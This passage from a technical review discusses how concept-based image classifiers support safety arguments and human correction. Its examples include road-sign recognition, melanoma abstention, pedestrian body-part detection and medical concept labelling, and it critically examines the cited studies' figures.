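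Concept-based classifiers were not among the six, but they could help explain failures such as the missed roadwork sign. The model misses the symbol, the head returns "yield", the assistant doesn't prompt the driver, and the car enters the construction zone. The engineer can confirm the step from concept to class by setting the symbol's value to 1 and recomputing the class. The cause of the miss is still unknown, because the concept values don't show whether it was blur, shadow or something else. The team could test for blur by adding increasing amounts of it to clear photographs and recording when the detector fails.

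Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the standards strictly, taking "causal" to mean that evidence must predict the effect of an intervention. They acknowledge that causal methods would have less of an advantage under other interpretations. Their trial also shows that an explanation of the right type can be incomplete. On 1,996 driving clips, their causal model linked only three of seven image disturbances to changes in the car's planned path, although a simple before-and-after comparison found effects for all seven.

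### Including the objections

Some newer approaches make doubts part of the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, in which engineers record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. They aim for an argument that no credible new information would overturn. Some researchers use large language models to look for defeaters, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026).

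For the roadwork sign, the engineer could begin with these objections:

| Claim | Objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol detector recognises the construction symbol | It may recognise the barriers or the whole sign | Images with the symbol removed, replaced or placed on other signs |
| The measured recall is correct | Class labels count hidden symbols as present | Labels for a sample of individual photographs |
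| The classifier can detect a missed symbol | The other concepts may describe another valid sign | A comparison of all rows in the table, followed by tests with single concepts missing |
| The class depends on the meaning of the concepts | Detector errors may carry information about the class | A head that uses a fixed table or was trained only on true concept values |

The objections also show when a team has to revise earlier decisions. Costa de Araujo and colleagues refer to AMLAS, a six-stage assurance method from York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the method in a journal version. The team works through scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and repeats stages as it discovers new weaknesses. If it finds during verification that the network confuses "roadwork" and "yield", it may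 need to add a concept, which means changing the requirements and labels as well as the network.

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, expect evidence about a single machine-learning component to support only low levels of safety integrity, partly because engineers can't trace the values inside a network to particular requirements. Even a strong argument about the classifier may therefore not be enough for uses that require higher levels. Thomas and Conrad propose intermediate requirements for narrowly defined operating conditions, which engineers can test separately. Concept requirements could serve a similar purpose for narrowly defined features.

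For most safety-critical uses, Thomas and Conrad also call for protection outside the component, such as a conventional algorithm that checks its output or a comparison with map data. In the construction zone, an up-to-date map of roadworks could show that the classifier had missed a sign, even when the concepts it detected were exactly those of a yield sign.

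## Using concepts while the system is running

While a classifier is running, people can use its concept values to decide when it should give no answer, to correct individual answers, and to repair the classifier. All of this requires someone who knows the correct concept values and has time to enter them. A dermatologist examining a photograph of a mole usually has that time, but a driver approaching a road sign doesn't.

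### Giving no answer

A classifier can abstain, returning no class when its confidence is too low. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) use abstention in a concept-based model. When the model abstains, a person checks a few selected concepts instead of taking over the whole case.

Joren and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and must be at least 90% confident. An earlier version of their paper includes some of the probabilities from the concept detectors: 0.7 for dots, 0.1 for pigmentation and 0.3 for irregular blood vessels. The class head averages its predictions over every possible concept vector, weighted by probability, and gives a 62% probability of melanoma, so the model abstains. A dermatologist then confirms that the dots are present and the irregular vessels are not, which changes 0.7 to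 1 and 0.3 to 0. The probability of melanoma rises to 95%, and the model returns "melanoma".

The model returns "melanoma" if the probability of melanoma is above 1 − *τ*, returns "no melanoma" if it is below *τ*, and otherwise abstains. Here *τ* is 0.1. If the probabilities are calibrated, at least a fraction 1 − *τ* of the answers are correct.

Calibration is a demanding condition because it depends on how common each class is. Joren and colleagues balanced their data so that both classes were equally common, but melanomas are much rarer in most clinics. Suppose only 5% of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, and lesions of each type otherwise look the same as in the data. A score of 95% from a model calibrated on the balanced data then means only a 50% chance of melanoma. A team therefore has to recalibrate the model for the place where it will run.

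The guarantee also sets the same limit on both kinds of error. With *τ* = 0.1, almost one in ten lesions that the model labels harmless could be a melanoma. A clinic would probably want separate thresholds, such as "melanoma" when the predicted probability of melanoma is above 90% but "no melanoma" only when it is below 1%.

### Choosing which concepts to check

Checking a concept is most useful if the detector is unsure about it and the class depends on it. Let *q* be the probability that the concept is present, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the probabilities of melanoma if a person finds it present or absent. Joren and colleagues rank the concepts by

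gain = *q*(1 − *q*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The gain is the variance of the melanoma probability after the check. Suppose that finding dots would raise the probability from 62% to 80%, and ruling them out would lower it to 20%. With *q* = 0.7, the gain is 0.21 × 0.36, or about 0.076. A concept with *q* = 0.1 and the same effect on the melanoma probability would have a gain of about 0.032, because the detector's prediction is already fairly certain. Even finding dots would leave the melanoma probability below 90%, so a person would have to check another concept.

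The next table shows coverage, the share of lesions for which the model gave an answer. People had a confirmation budget of 20%.

| Required confidence | Network without concepts | Safeguard, nobody checks | Ordinary concept model, random checks | Safeguard, selected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 52.9% |
| 90% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| 85% | 0% | 14.3% | 41.4% | 100% |
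| 80% | 0% | 34.3% | 41.4% | 100% |

The last two columns differ both in how the models handle uncertainty and in which concepts people checked. The earlier version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly, separates these effects. At 90% confidence, the safeguard covered 37.1% of lesions when people checked random concepts and 68.6% when they checked selected ones, so the selection made a large difference.

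The evidence is limited, however. Every coverage figure for melanoma is a multiple of 1/70, which suggests a test set of about 70 lesions. The model would then have answered 51 of them at 90% confidence, too few to verify that 90% of the answers are correct. The method also assumes that the person is always right about a concept.

A concept-based model can need more help than an ordinary one. In a task to recognise flycatchers, a family of birds, a network without concepts answered 82.7% of cases at 90% confidence, while the concept-based safeguard answered 36.5% before anyone checked a concept. Checking selected concepts raised the safeguard's figure to 100%, but a team should compare the extra coverage with the work the checks take.

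*Measuring What Matters* proposes a measure for this comparison. The work saved is the coverage minus the average share of concepts that people check per case. If a model answers 73% of cases after people have checked an average of 2 out of 17 concepts, it saves 0.73 − 2/17, or about 61% of the work. This assumes that every check takes the same effort, although the measure also allows the effort to vary.

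The amount of checking saved depends on the rule the class head applies. One benchmark task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model accepts a board only if it predicts that all 27 are valid, so a single wrong prediction makes it reject a valid board. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 24% of valid boards. Checking one or two doubtful concepts can then replace checking the whole board.

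### Correcting a concept

A person can also correct a model after it has given an answer. In an intervention, the person overwrites a concept value and the class head recomputes the class without rerunning the detectors. A head trained on soft concepts may never have received an exact 0 or 1, so Marcou and colleagues replace a confirmed concept's score with the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data, and a rejected concept's score with the 5th percentile.

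Most studies simulate the person by copying values from the concept labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of all concepts that the labels list as present, which increased accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. The change corrected 60.7% of the errors (about 830) but made 9.9% of the correct predictions wrong (about 440). The paper only raised scores, so any concept that the model had falsely detected stayed in place.

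Real users correct much less. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images each. They received a second opinion from a model that was right on 70% of these images, and could adjust 22 concepts with sliders. Only seven adjusted any, on about 32 of the 120 images, and 14 of their 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis.

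In a larger study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the value of their cards. Overall, Furby and colleagues found that concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. Corrections often increased trust in the model, sometimes when it was wrong. A safety case that relies on human corrections therefore needs tests with the people who will make them, because simulated corrections assume that users notice every error.

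### When a correct correction makes the result worse

Two concept errors can cancel each other. Suppose a class head computes the score 1 + 2 × (dots) − 2 × (regular pigment network) and returns "melanoma" if the score is positive. A melanoma with both features scores 1. If the detectors miss both features, the score is still 1 and the diagnosis is still right. If a dermatologist then corrects only the pigment network, the score falls to −1 and the model returns "no melanoma" until someone also corrects the dots.

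Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often partial corrections do harm. They trained bird classifiers on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and gave each model a side channel for information missing from its list. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average prediction loss along the way. They counted an order as harmful if the loss at any point was higher than before the first correction.

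In a defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga recommends training such models to classify well when all concepts have their true values. This worked for complete corrections, which then reduced the loss by 0.0019 on average instead of increasing it by 0.0198. But 91.2% of correction orders still passed through a harmful state. Verghese and colleagues also prove that corrections can increase the error by any amount even if the leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage.

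They attribute the harm from corrections to combinations of values that the class head rarely received in training. The head learns which concept outputs and side-channel values usually occur together, but a correction changes the concept and leaves the side channel as it was. The harm was greater when the concept list left out more of the information needed to predict the class. It can also occur with a complete list if a person corrects only one of several related concepts.

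Their remedy is another penalty during training. They correct a random set of concepts, correct one more, and penalise any increase in the loss, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 adds a penalty of 0.15 and a fall adds none. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The shares are high partly because they count even tiny increases. But the loss is an average over many birds, so it can hide individual images for which a correction did serious harm.

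A nearest-centroid head with a fixed table doesn't have this problem. When a person sets a concept to the value in the correct class's row, the distance to that row falls by the size of the change. The distance to any other row falls by at most that much, so no other class can overtake the correct one.

This holds only if the operator enters the value from the table. Suppose snow covers the symbol on a roadwork sign, but the detector still picks up a trace of it. An operator who truthfully enters "no construction symbol" leaves the sign equally close to 14 warning signs. Operators therefore need to know whether to enter what is visible or what the sign's design contains.

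If the classifier has a learned head, the team should test concept corrections before release. It can correct the concepts on labelled test images in the order that users will follow, and count how many right answers become wrong after each step.

### Why corrections can fail on unfamiliar images

Corrections matter most when the image is unusual, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that many newer models benefit least from corrections on such images.

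When an image is noisy, a concept embedding model may return the wrong class even after a person has corrected every concept. This happens because the model passes the class head extra information beyond whether each concept is present. For each concept, it computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right list, but noise in the image can give that list values unlike any in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

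In a standard concept bottleneck model, a correction replaces a concept's output with a constant such as 1. Once all concepts are corrected, the head receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one, so accuracy is the same. However, the standard model is less accurate when the concept list is incomplete. With a quarter of the usual CUB concepts, clean images and no corrections, it was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the concept embedding model.

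Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM to avoid this choice. It represents each concept by a fixed list of numbers plus an adjustment computed from the image, and multiplies the adjustment by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5, *H* is 1 and the adjustment disappears. At 0.99, *H* is about 0.08 and about 92% of the adjustment remains. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM improved accuracy after corrections by up to about 48% over the concept embedding model.

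The method works only if unfamiliar images make the detectors unsure. A detector that is confidently wrong keeps its adjustment, and its confidence can also stop a safeguard from abstaining. MixCEM also can't help if the image is too poor for the expert to recognise the concept. Without corrections, its accuracy on birds fell from 74.5% to 29.7% when noise affected 5% of the pixels, so corrections don't remove the need for a detector that tolerates such images.

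### Spreading one correction to related concepts

Checking many concepts one by one takes time, and related concepts are often wrong together. If a person reports that a bird's breast is yellow, its underparts are probably yellow too. Several models use such relations to update other concepts after a correction. Marcou and colleagues describe three approaches:

- Stochastic concept bottleneck models learn how the concept scores vary together and shift related scores by the expected amount.
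- Energy-based models look for the combination of concepts and class that best fits the image and the corrected value.
- Causal concept graphs pass a correction only from causes to their effects.

Marcou and colleagues' own model extends the stochastic approach to include a side channel. On CUB with 22 concepts, its accuracy was 68.2% before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic model without a side channel. Simulated human corrections to all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. But when the researchers enlarged the side channel from 20 outputs to 500 and did not train the model for corrections, correcting concepts hardly changed its accuracy.

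Spreading a correction to related concepts can also introduce errors. On animal photographs, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall, but further corrections reversed this. The model learns which concepts tend to occur together, and these correlations can mislead when an image is unusual. If stop symbols and octagons nearly always appear together, a model could report a stop symbol after a person confirms the octagon, even if snow has hidden the symbol or someone has removed it. The log should therefore record which values a person confirmed and which the model inferred from them.

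### When there is no time to ask

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in less than six seconds. A person can't check concepts in that time, so the car needs an automatic response whenever the classifier abstains. It can wait for the next camera frames, in which the sign is larger, or consult a map. It can also act on the concepts that are clear. An upward-pointing white triangle with a red border is a warning sign, so the car can slow down even if it can't identify the symbol.

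The response should depend on which mistake would be worse. In the construction zone assistant, a sign that might be "roadwork" should trigger the same request to the driver as a certain one. Some of these requests will be unnecessary, and drivers may start to ignore them if there are too many. The team therefore has to set limits on both abstentions and errors, and measure both in fog, rain and darkness, because high coverage on clear days can hide the fact that a classifier abstains on almost every sign in fog.

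Abstaining, like the rules on allowed concept combinations, might not have caught the error when Costa de Araujo and colleagues' model classified the roadwork sign as "yield". If the symbol detector outputs "no symbol" with high confidence, the class head's confidence is high too. In driving, people can usually correct concepts only afterwards, when they review the logs to find which detector to repair.

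### Removing a concept

Correcting single images doesn't repair a classifier that relies on the wrong concept. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies deleting that concept. It uses models that find their own concepts, which can include backgrounds such as "beach" or "forest". One task was separating waterbirds from landbirds in data where the background usually matched the bird. Six people marked the concepts they considered irrelevant.

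The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. PIP-Net uses typical image patches as concepts, while the post-hoc model uses phrases that a vision-language model compares with the image.

| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retraining with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

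Removal alone made the post-hoc model much worse on average, although the results varied widely between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that its short list of roughly 10 to 30 concepts made it depend on the backgrounds. PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts and could use others instead. Ordinary retraining partly restored the shortcut, because the training images still linked birds to backgrounds. For example, after people removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the post-hoc model started to use "water".

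CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, also changes the training data. It uses the scores of the removed concepts to estimate which images follow the misleading pattern. A small classifier compares the real data with a copy in which the class labels are shuffled, and outputs the probability *η* that an image and its label come from the shuffled copy. Each image gets the weight *η*/(1 − *η*), so a waterbird on grass with *η* = 0.8 has a weight of 4, while one on a beach with *η* = 0.2 has 0.25. The method also mixes unwanted backgrounds into images with low weights. The post-hoc model's accuracy of 51.9% still had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so a team couldn't rely on a single run.

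Removing a concept from a hand-written table brings rows closer together. Without the construction symbol, the distance between "roadwork" and "bicycles crossing" falls from 2 to 1, and between "roadwork" and "yield" from 3 to 2. The team then has to compare all rows again and may need to add another concept.

### What to retest after replacing a module

Replacing one module of a modular concept model invalidates earlier tests of the whole classifier, but not earlier tests of the other modules. The following list uses a new module for the digit 1 as an example.

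1. **The module itself.** Measure its misses and false alarms, and repeat the tests that erase or replace the digit. Compare it with the old module sign by sign, because an unchanged average can hide new errors.
2. **Errors shared with other modules.** The new module may fail on the same blurred images as the module for the digit 2, even if the old one didn't.
3. **The class head and its thresholds.** If the old module scored faint digits at 0.4 and the new one scores them at 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 now has a different effect. Recalibrate the concept probabilities, then check accuracy and coverage at the abstention threshold. A fixed table can stay as it is, but a head trained on the old module's outputs may need retraining.
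4. **Every class that uses the concept, and its close neighbours.** These include the speed limits of 100 and 120, and also 20, which a falsely detected 1 turns into 120.
5. **All other classes.** A 0 in the table also affects the distance, so a false alarm can change the result for a sign without digits. Run the complete test set again.
6. **Corrections.** Repeat the rehearsal with a learned head. If the model spreads corrections, estimate the relations between concept scores again, because they describe the old module.

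With a shared concept layer, the team has to repeat the first step for all the concepts. After removing a concept, it should also retest the remaining ones, because they may now rely on the same shortcut.

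## Moving from traffic signs to pedestrians, medical images and product defects

A traffic sign classifier can use an exact table because a traffic authority designed the signs to be read, which is not true of pedestrians, tumours or dents in a plastic housing. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call this the main external threat to the validity of their approach, because the features that make up a pedestrian are subtle and hard to define.

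Four things change outside traffic signs. Members of one class show many combinations of concepts, so one row per class is not enough. Many concepts come in degrees or are partly hidden, so 0 and 1 describe them poorly. Experts disagree about what an image shows, so the training labels are uncertain. And no regulation lists everything that matters, so the class may depend on a concept that nobody wrote down.

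### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Suppose a classifier uses the concepts "head", "torso" and "legs" to decide whether part of an image contains a pedestrian. Seven of the eight possible concept vectors are valid for "pedestrian", because any combination with at least one visible part can occur. For example, a pedestrian whose legs are hidden by a parked car has the vector (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1), the obvious row for the class.

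Picking the nearest row, or nearest-centroid matching, can still miss a partly hidden pedestrian. If "pedestrian" has the row (1, 1, 1) and "no pedestrian" has (0, 0, 0), a person whose head alone shows above the car is at distance 1 from "no pedestrian" and 2 from "pedestrian". With these rows, the method requires at least two of the three parts to detect a pedestrian.

An engineer could set a different minimum. In the following table, each detector finds a visible part 95% of the time and wrongly reports a part in 1% of regions without a pedestrian. The errors are independent, and the table excludes false detections of hidden parts.

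| Parts required | Missed, fully visible | Missed, legs hidden | Missed, only head visible | False alarms per empty region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.0001% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 9.8% | 100% | 0.03% |
| At least one | 0.01% | 0.3% | 5% | 3.0% |

A pedestrian detector that examines 1,000 empty regions in each image would raise about 30 false alarms per image if it needed to find only one body part. Requiring two parts would reduce this to about one false alarm in every three images, but the detector would then miss anyone whose head is the only visible part.

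Real errors also occur together. Dark clothing at night can hide the torso and the legs from both detectors. Lee and colleagues explain the most permissive rule by saying that a head is part of a person and should therefore imply one. They also mention that a car has to distinguish real pedestrians from people pictured in advertisements on trucks. Such a picture can show all three parts and pass even the strictest rule, so they want concepts that draw on movement and other sensors.

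Another option is to give each concept a third value, "hidden", and leave hidden concepts out of the distance. A visible head with a hidden torso and legs then matches "pedestrian" exactly, but the decision would depend on the head detector alone. The system would also have to distinguish a hidden leg from a missing one, and someone would have to label the difference.

Parts of pedestrians are often hidden in traffic. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, sorted the pedestrians in 500 real street photographs by distance and visibility. Objects or other people largely hid 726 (40%) of the 1,804 pedestrians within 48 metres.

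### Body parts inside a pedestrian detector

Feifel's doctoral dissertation, defended in Oldenburg in December 2025, builds on methods he and his colleagues published from 2021 to 2023 and tests body-part concepts in unusual detail. His detector draws a box around each person in a single photograph. A standard image network, called the backbone, first turns the photograph into a grid with a quarter of its resolution in each direction. At each grid position, it outputs a list of numbers *z* that describes the surrounding part of the image. One branch of the detector uses these lists to predict the centre and size of each box, and another marks the positions that show a head, torso, arm or leg.

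In an earlier design, Feifel let the network learn four typical patterns for the centre of a pedestrian without naming them. When he looked at the pedestrians closest to each pattern, he could hardly tell how the patterns differed. He then switched to body parts, which people can name and label.

For each body part, the network learns a reference point *c*, a list of numbers of the same length as *z*. The squared distance between them is

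Δ = Σₖ (*z*ₖ − *c*ₖ)²

The smaller the distance, the more likely it is that the position shows that part. If *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, and *β* and *η* are numbers set in training, the probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*m* − Δ)/*s* − *η*))

The probability reaches 0.5 at the critical distance *m* + *ηs*/*β*. With *m* = 1, *s* = 0.2, *β* = 2 and *η* = −8, the critical distance is 0.2, and a position at distance 0.05 has a probability of about 0.82.

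Besides the usual losses for boxes and body parts, training minimises two others. The clustering loss is the average squared distance between positions that show a part and that part's reference point, so minimising it pulls them together. The separation loss pushes positions that show the background or other body parts away from the reference point, up to three times the critical distance, or 0.6 in the example. For a position at distance *δ*, this loss is (*ψ* × (0.6 − *δ*))², where the weight *ψ* falls from 1 at the critical distance of 0.2 to 0.0001 at 0.6. A background position at distance 0.2 therefore adds 0.16, while one at 0.4 adds only 0.000004, so training concentrates on positions that the network might mistake for a body part.

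The body parts give structure to the network's internal space, but they are not separate modules. All four share one backbone with the branch that predicts the boxes, so retraining for arms could change the results for heads and boxes too. Feifel notes that nothing in the network assembles a person from detected parts, and leaves this to future work. The main link between parts and boxes is a simple plausibility rule, which in his baseline rejects any box that contains no body part. An engineer therefore can't claim that the image affects the decision only through the concepts, as it does in a concept bottleneck model, and correcting a missed head would not produce a missing box.

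### What the body parts changed

Feifel measures how many clearly visible pedestrians the detector misses in two zones. The nearer zone extends to 24 metres, his estimate of the stopping distance from 30 km/h, and the farther to 48 metres, his estimate for 50 km/h. The formula and values he lists give 22 and 45 metres, so his limits are slightly cautious. He takes the geometric average of the miss rate over nine detector settings, which range from one false detection per 100 images to one per image.

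The baseline has the same two branches but no reference points or extra losses. Feifel compared the two designs on SynPeDS, a set of computer-generated street scenes, using two backbones, MDLA and HRNet.

| Backbone | Zone | Missed by baseline | Missed with reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLA | Up to 24 m | 3.76% | 3.45% |
| MDLA | 24–48 m | 3.29% | 3.18% |
| HRNet | Up to 24 m | 4.69% | 4.68% |
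| HRNet | 24–48 m | 3.22% | 3.24% |

Feifel concludes that the concept-based detector does better on all his measures, but this is true only with MDLA. The ranking also depends on which false detections count. When he allowed one false detection of any kind per image, the concept-based detector missed 40 of the 2,083 clearly visible pedestrians in the nearer zone (1.92%) and the baseline missed 36 (1.73%). When he counted only "ghost detections", boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, and allowed one per ten images, the concept-based detector missed 43 and the baseline 47. The dissertation doesn't report how much these figures vary between training runs, so a difference of four people is weak evidence for either design. The results suggest that the added structure doesn't reduce accuracy much.

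Feifel also proposes "assurance metrics", which measure the network's internal structure instead of its detections. One of them, cluster quality, uses two distances from a reference point. 99% of the positions showing a given part lie within distance *a*, and 99% of the background lies beyond distance *b*. Cluster quality is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, it is 0.9, and a negative value means the two groups overlap. The concept-based detector scored 0.91 and the baseline −0.19.

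These figures need checking before they go into a safety case. Feifel also calculates the score with medians instead of the 99% limits. This can only make *a* smaller and *b* larger, so the score should rise or stay the same, yet the dissertation reports a fall from 0.91 to 0.85. The silhouette coefficient, an older measure of the same kind, is also better for the concept-based detector (0.29 compared with 0.10), so the direction of the result is probably right.

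Even a correct score would reveal little about what the detector has learned. Training rewarded tight, well-separated groups in one network and not in the other, so the comparison mostly confirms that the extra losses worked. Feifel argues that this is useful evidence because the design is based on an explicit assumption about the internal space, which a team can test. But a network could form a tidy group for "head" by responding to whatever sits above a torso. Erasing heads from images would test for this. His robustness test changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of images and measured the effect on cluster quality. Changing the hue caused the largest drop, 0.11. The test doesn't show how many more pedestrians the detector missed.

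In an experiment on real photographs, Feifel gave an ordinary detector the body-part branch and the rule that a box must contain at least one body part. With the MDLA backbone, the miss rate in the nearer zone fell from 1.16% to 0.24% when only ghost detections counted as false alarms. When all false detections counted, it rose from 2.18% to 3.03%, and it also rose with the other three backbones. Feifel attributes the increase to boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place. Because he added the branch and the rule together, their separate effects are unknown.

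The miss rates also leave out the largely hidden pedestrians, for whom detecting body parts should help most. Feifel argues that a car that detects the person at the front of a group will also avoid those behind, but this doesn't help a child about to step out between two parked cars. In the real photographs, objects, sometimes together with other people, largely hid 149 of the 656 pedestrians in the nearer zone.

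### Training on synthetic streets

Outlining body parts in photographs by hand takes a lot of work, but a program that generates street scenes can produce the outlines automatically. Feifel's third method, ConDA, therefore trains on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. First, a frozen copy of the concept-based detector, trained only on synthetic scenes, labels the real photographs. Boxes with a confidence above 0.6 count as pedestrians, and training ignores those between 0.1 and 0.6. For body parts, training ignores positions with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. A second copy, the student, learns from both the synthetic labels and these automatic ones. The final detector is a third copy, whose weights are a running average of the student's.

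The method can reinforce its own mistakes. If the frozen copy gives a real pedestrian a confidence below 0.1, the student learns to treat that person as background.

The next table shows results on real photographs. Overlap is again the shared area of the predicted and true body parts divided by their combined area.

| Detector | Training images | Missed up to 24 m | Missed at 24–48 m | Body-part overlap up to 24 m |
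|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Synthetic | 19.8% | 25.8% | 47.9% |
| With reference points | Synthetic | 17.4% | 25.7% | 60.1% |
| ConDA | Synthetic, plus unlabelled real | 8.3% | 14.8% | 66.7% |
| Baseline | Labelled real | 3.0% | 5.7% | 74.9% |

The reference points made the body parts much easier to recognise in real photographs but hardly reduced the number of missed pedestrians in the farther zone. ConDA then halved the miss rate in the nearer zone, but it still missed roughly 34 of 416 people there, compared with 13 for the baseline trained on labelled photographs.

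Feifel didn't apply the same self-training to the baseline, so it is unclear how much of ConDA's gain depends on body parts. He also selected the best saved version of each network by its results on the labelled photographs used for the final test. The figures are therefore probably better than they would be on new photographs, and ConDA relied partly on real labels.

### Medical concepts and new hospitals

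Doctors have written criteria for many diseases, so concepts are easier to list for medical images than for pedestrians. Concepts can also reveal more than a highlighted region. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (2026) gives the example of a heat map centred on the edge of a lung nodule, a small growth in the lung. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or the texture.

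Many medical concepts come in degrees. *ORBIT‐AMD*, a 2026 model for a disease of the central retina, uses eight concepts, including the area of drusen, which are deposits under the retina. A 0/1 table would need a cut-off for this area, and two eyes just above and below it would get opposite values. Soft concepts don't automatically solve this, because a 60% probability that drusen are present doesn't measure their area. The model therefore represents area and volume as standardised quantities.

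A fixed image-processing program, not human graders, produced the concept values in ORBIT‐AMD. This makes it possible to label a large collection, but the detectors can learn the program's mistakes. High concept accuracy would then show that the detectors agree with the program, but not necessarily with an eye doctor.

Human labels are also uncertain. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025), three pathologists annotated each tissue image with patterns that determine how aggressive a cancer looks. They disagreed more than expected about some patterns, including isolated tumour cells and comedonecrosis, a form of cell death inside glands. The researchers suggest that this may be because these patterns are rare and only a few pathologists labelled each image.

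One response is to train on soft labels. If two of three pathologists see a pattern, its label is 0.67 instead of 1. Evaluation usually still relies on hard labels, which discard the minority opinion even if the model has estimated it perfectly. Expert disagreement also affects safety requirements. Suppose the pathologists split two to one on 10% of images. On average, each pathologist then disagrees with the majority on 3.3% of all images. A detector required to match the majority on 99% of images would therefore have to agree with it more often than the experts do on average.

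Differences in scanners, patients and practices between hospitals add another difficulty. The lung nodule paper cites an earlier model that predicted both malignancy and visible signs of disease. On a public dataset, it gave a malignant nodule a higher score than a benign one in about 99.2% of pairs. Although the model also predicted these signs, the figure fell to 92.3% on data from an independent hospital, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose almost tenfold, from about 0.8% to 7.7%.

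*Beyond Explanation* (2026) tests a concept layer on ovarian ultrasound from the Mayo Clinic, with 361 samples for training and 164 for testing. On the test samples, the concept layer matched the accuracy of an uninterpretable baseline. This comparison is imprecise, because with 164 samples and an accuracy of, say, 85%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about five percentage points either way. On another 644 samples that differed from the training data, the concept model initially performed much like the baseline, and refining it after interventions on its concepts noticeably improved its accuracy.

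Correcting concepts without further training seems less dependable. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), these corrections often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve results on medical images from unfamiliar sources. A hospital that plans to rely on them should therefore test them on its own images.

### Labels for the class instead of the image

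Using one set of concept labels per class, as Koh and colleagues did for CUB, is cheaper than labelling each image. In medicine, however, a majority vote within each class could turn a concept into a copy of the diagnosis. Suppose 70% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border. A majority vote would label every melanoma "irregular" and every harmless mole "regular". The labels would be wrong for 30% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles, and an irregular-border detector trained on them would learn to recognise melanoma instead.

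*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) proposes a compromise for cancer images. The model learns in the usual way from patients whose own images have concept labels. For the others, an additional loss compares the distribution of predicted concepts with what is known about each diagnosis. In the example above, the loss would push the model to predict irregular borders in about 70% of the unlabelled melanomas instead of all of them. This preserves the variation within a class, but a detector could reach 70% by choosing the wrong patients, so the team still needs individually labelled test images.

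These weaknesses affect much of the research on concept bottleneck models. *Measuring What Matters* surveys the datasets used in 123 papers since 2020. CUB appears in 72 of the papers, and the survey describes its concept labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. Of the five medical image sets it lists, four have subjective concepts and the fifth, a set of knee X-rays, has missing values.

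### Changing one property at a time

With real data, it is hard to tell whether poor results come from the model, the labels or the concept list. The benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters*, published in June 2026, use generated images with known concepts and a known rule, so researchers can change one property and keep the others fixed.

One task is to sort fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The complete concept list treats foot shape as a single concept, "pointy or flat". The other list names the six foot designs in the training data, although the test data contains ten. The table shows a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy before and after corrections. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

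| Concept list | Person correcting | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete | Right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Six foot designs | Always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Six foot designs | Right 80% of the time | 77.6% | 81.8% | 80.5% |

In the test data, 40% of the robots had a foot design that was missing from the longer list. After perfect corrections, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. With the single concept for foot shape, the figures were 91% and 93%. A broad concept can cover new variants that are missing from a list of known ones. By the same reasoning, "leg" is a safer concept for pedestrians than a list of trouser types.

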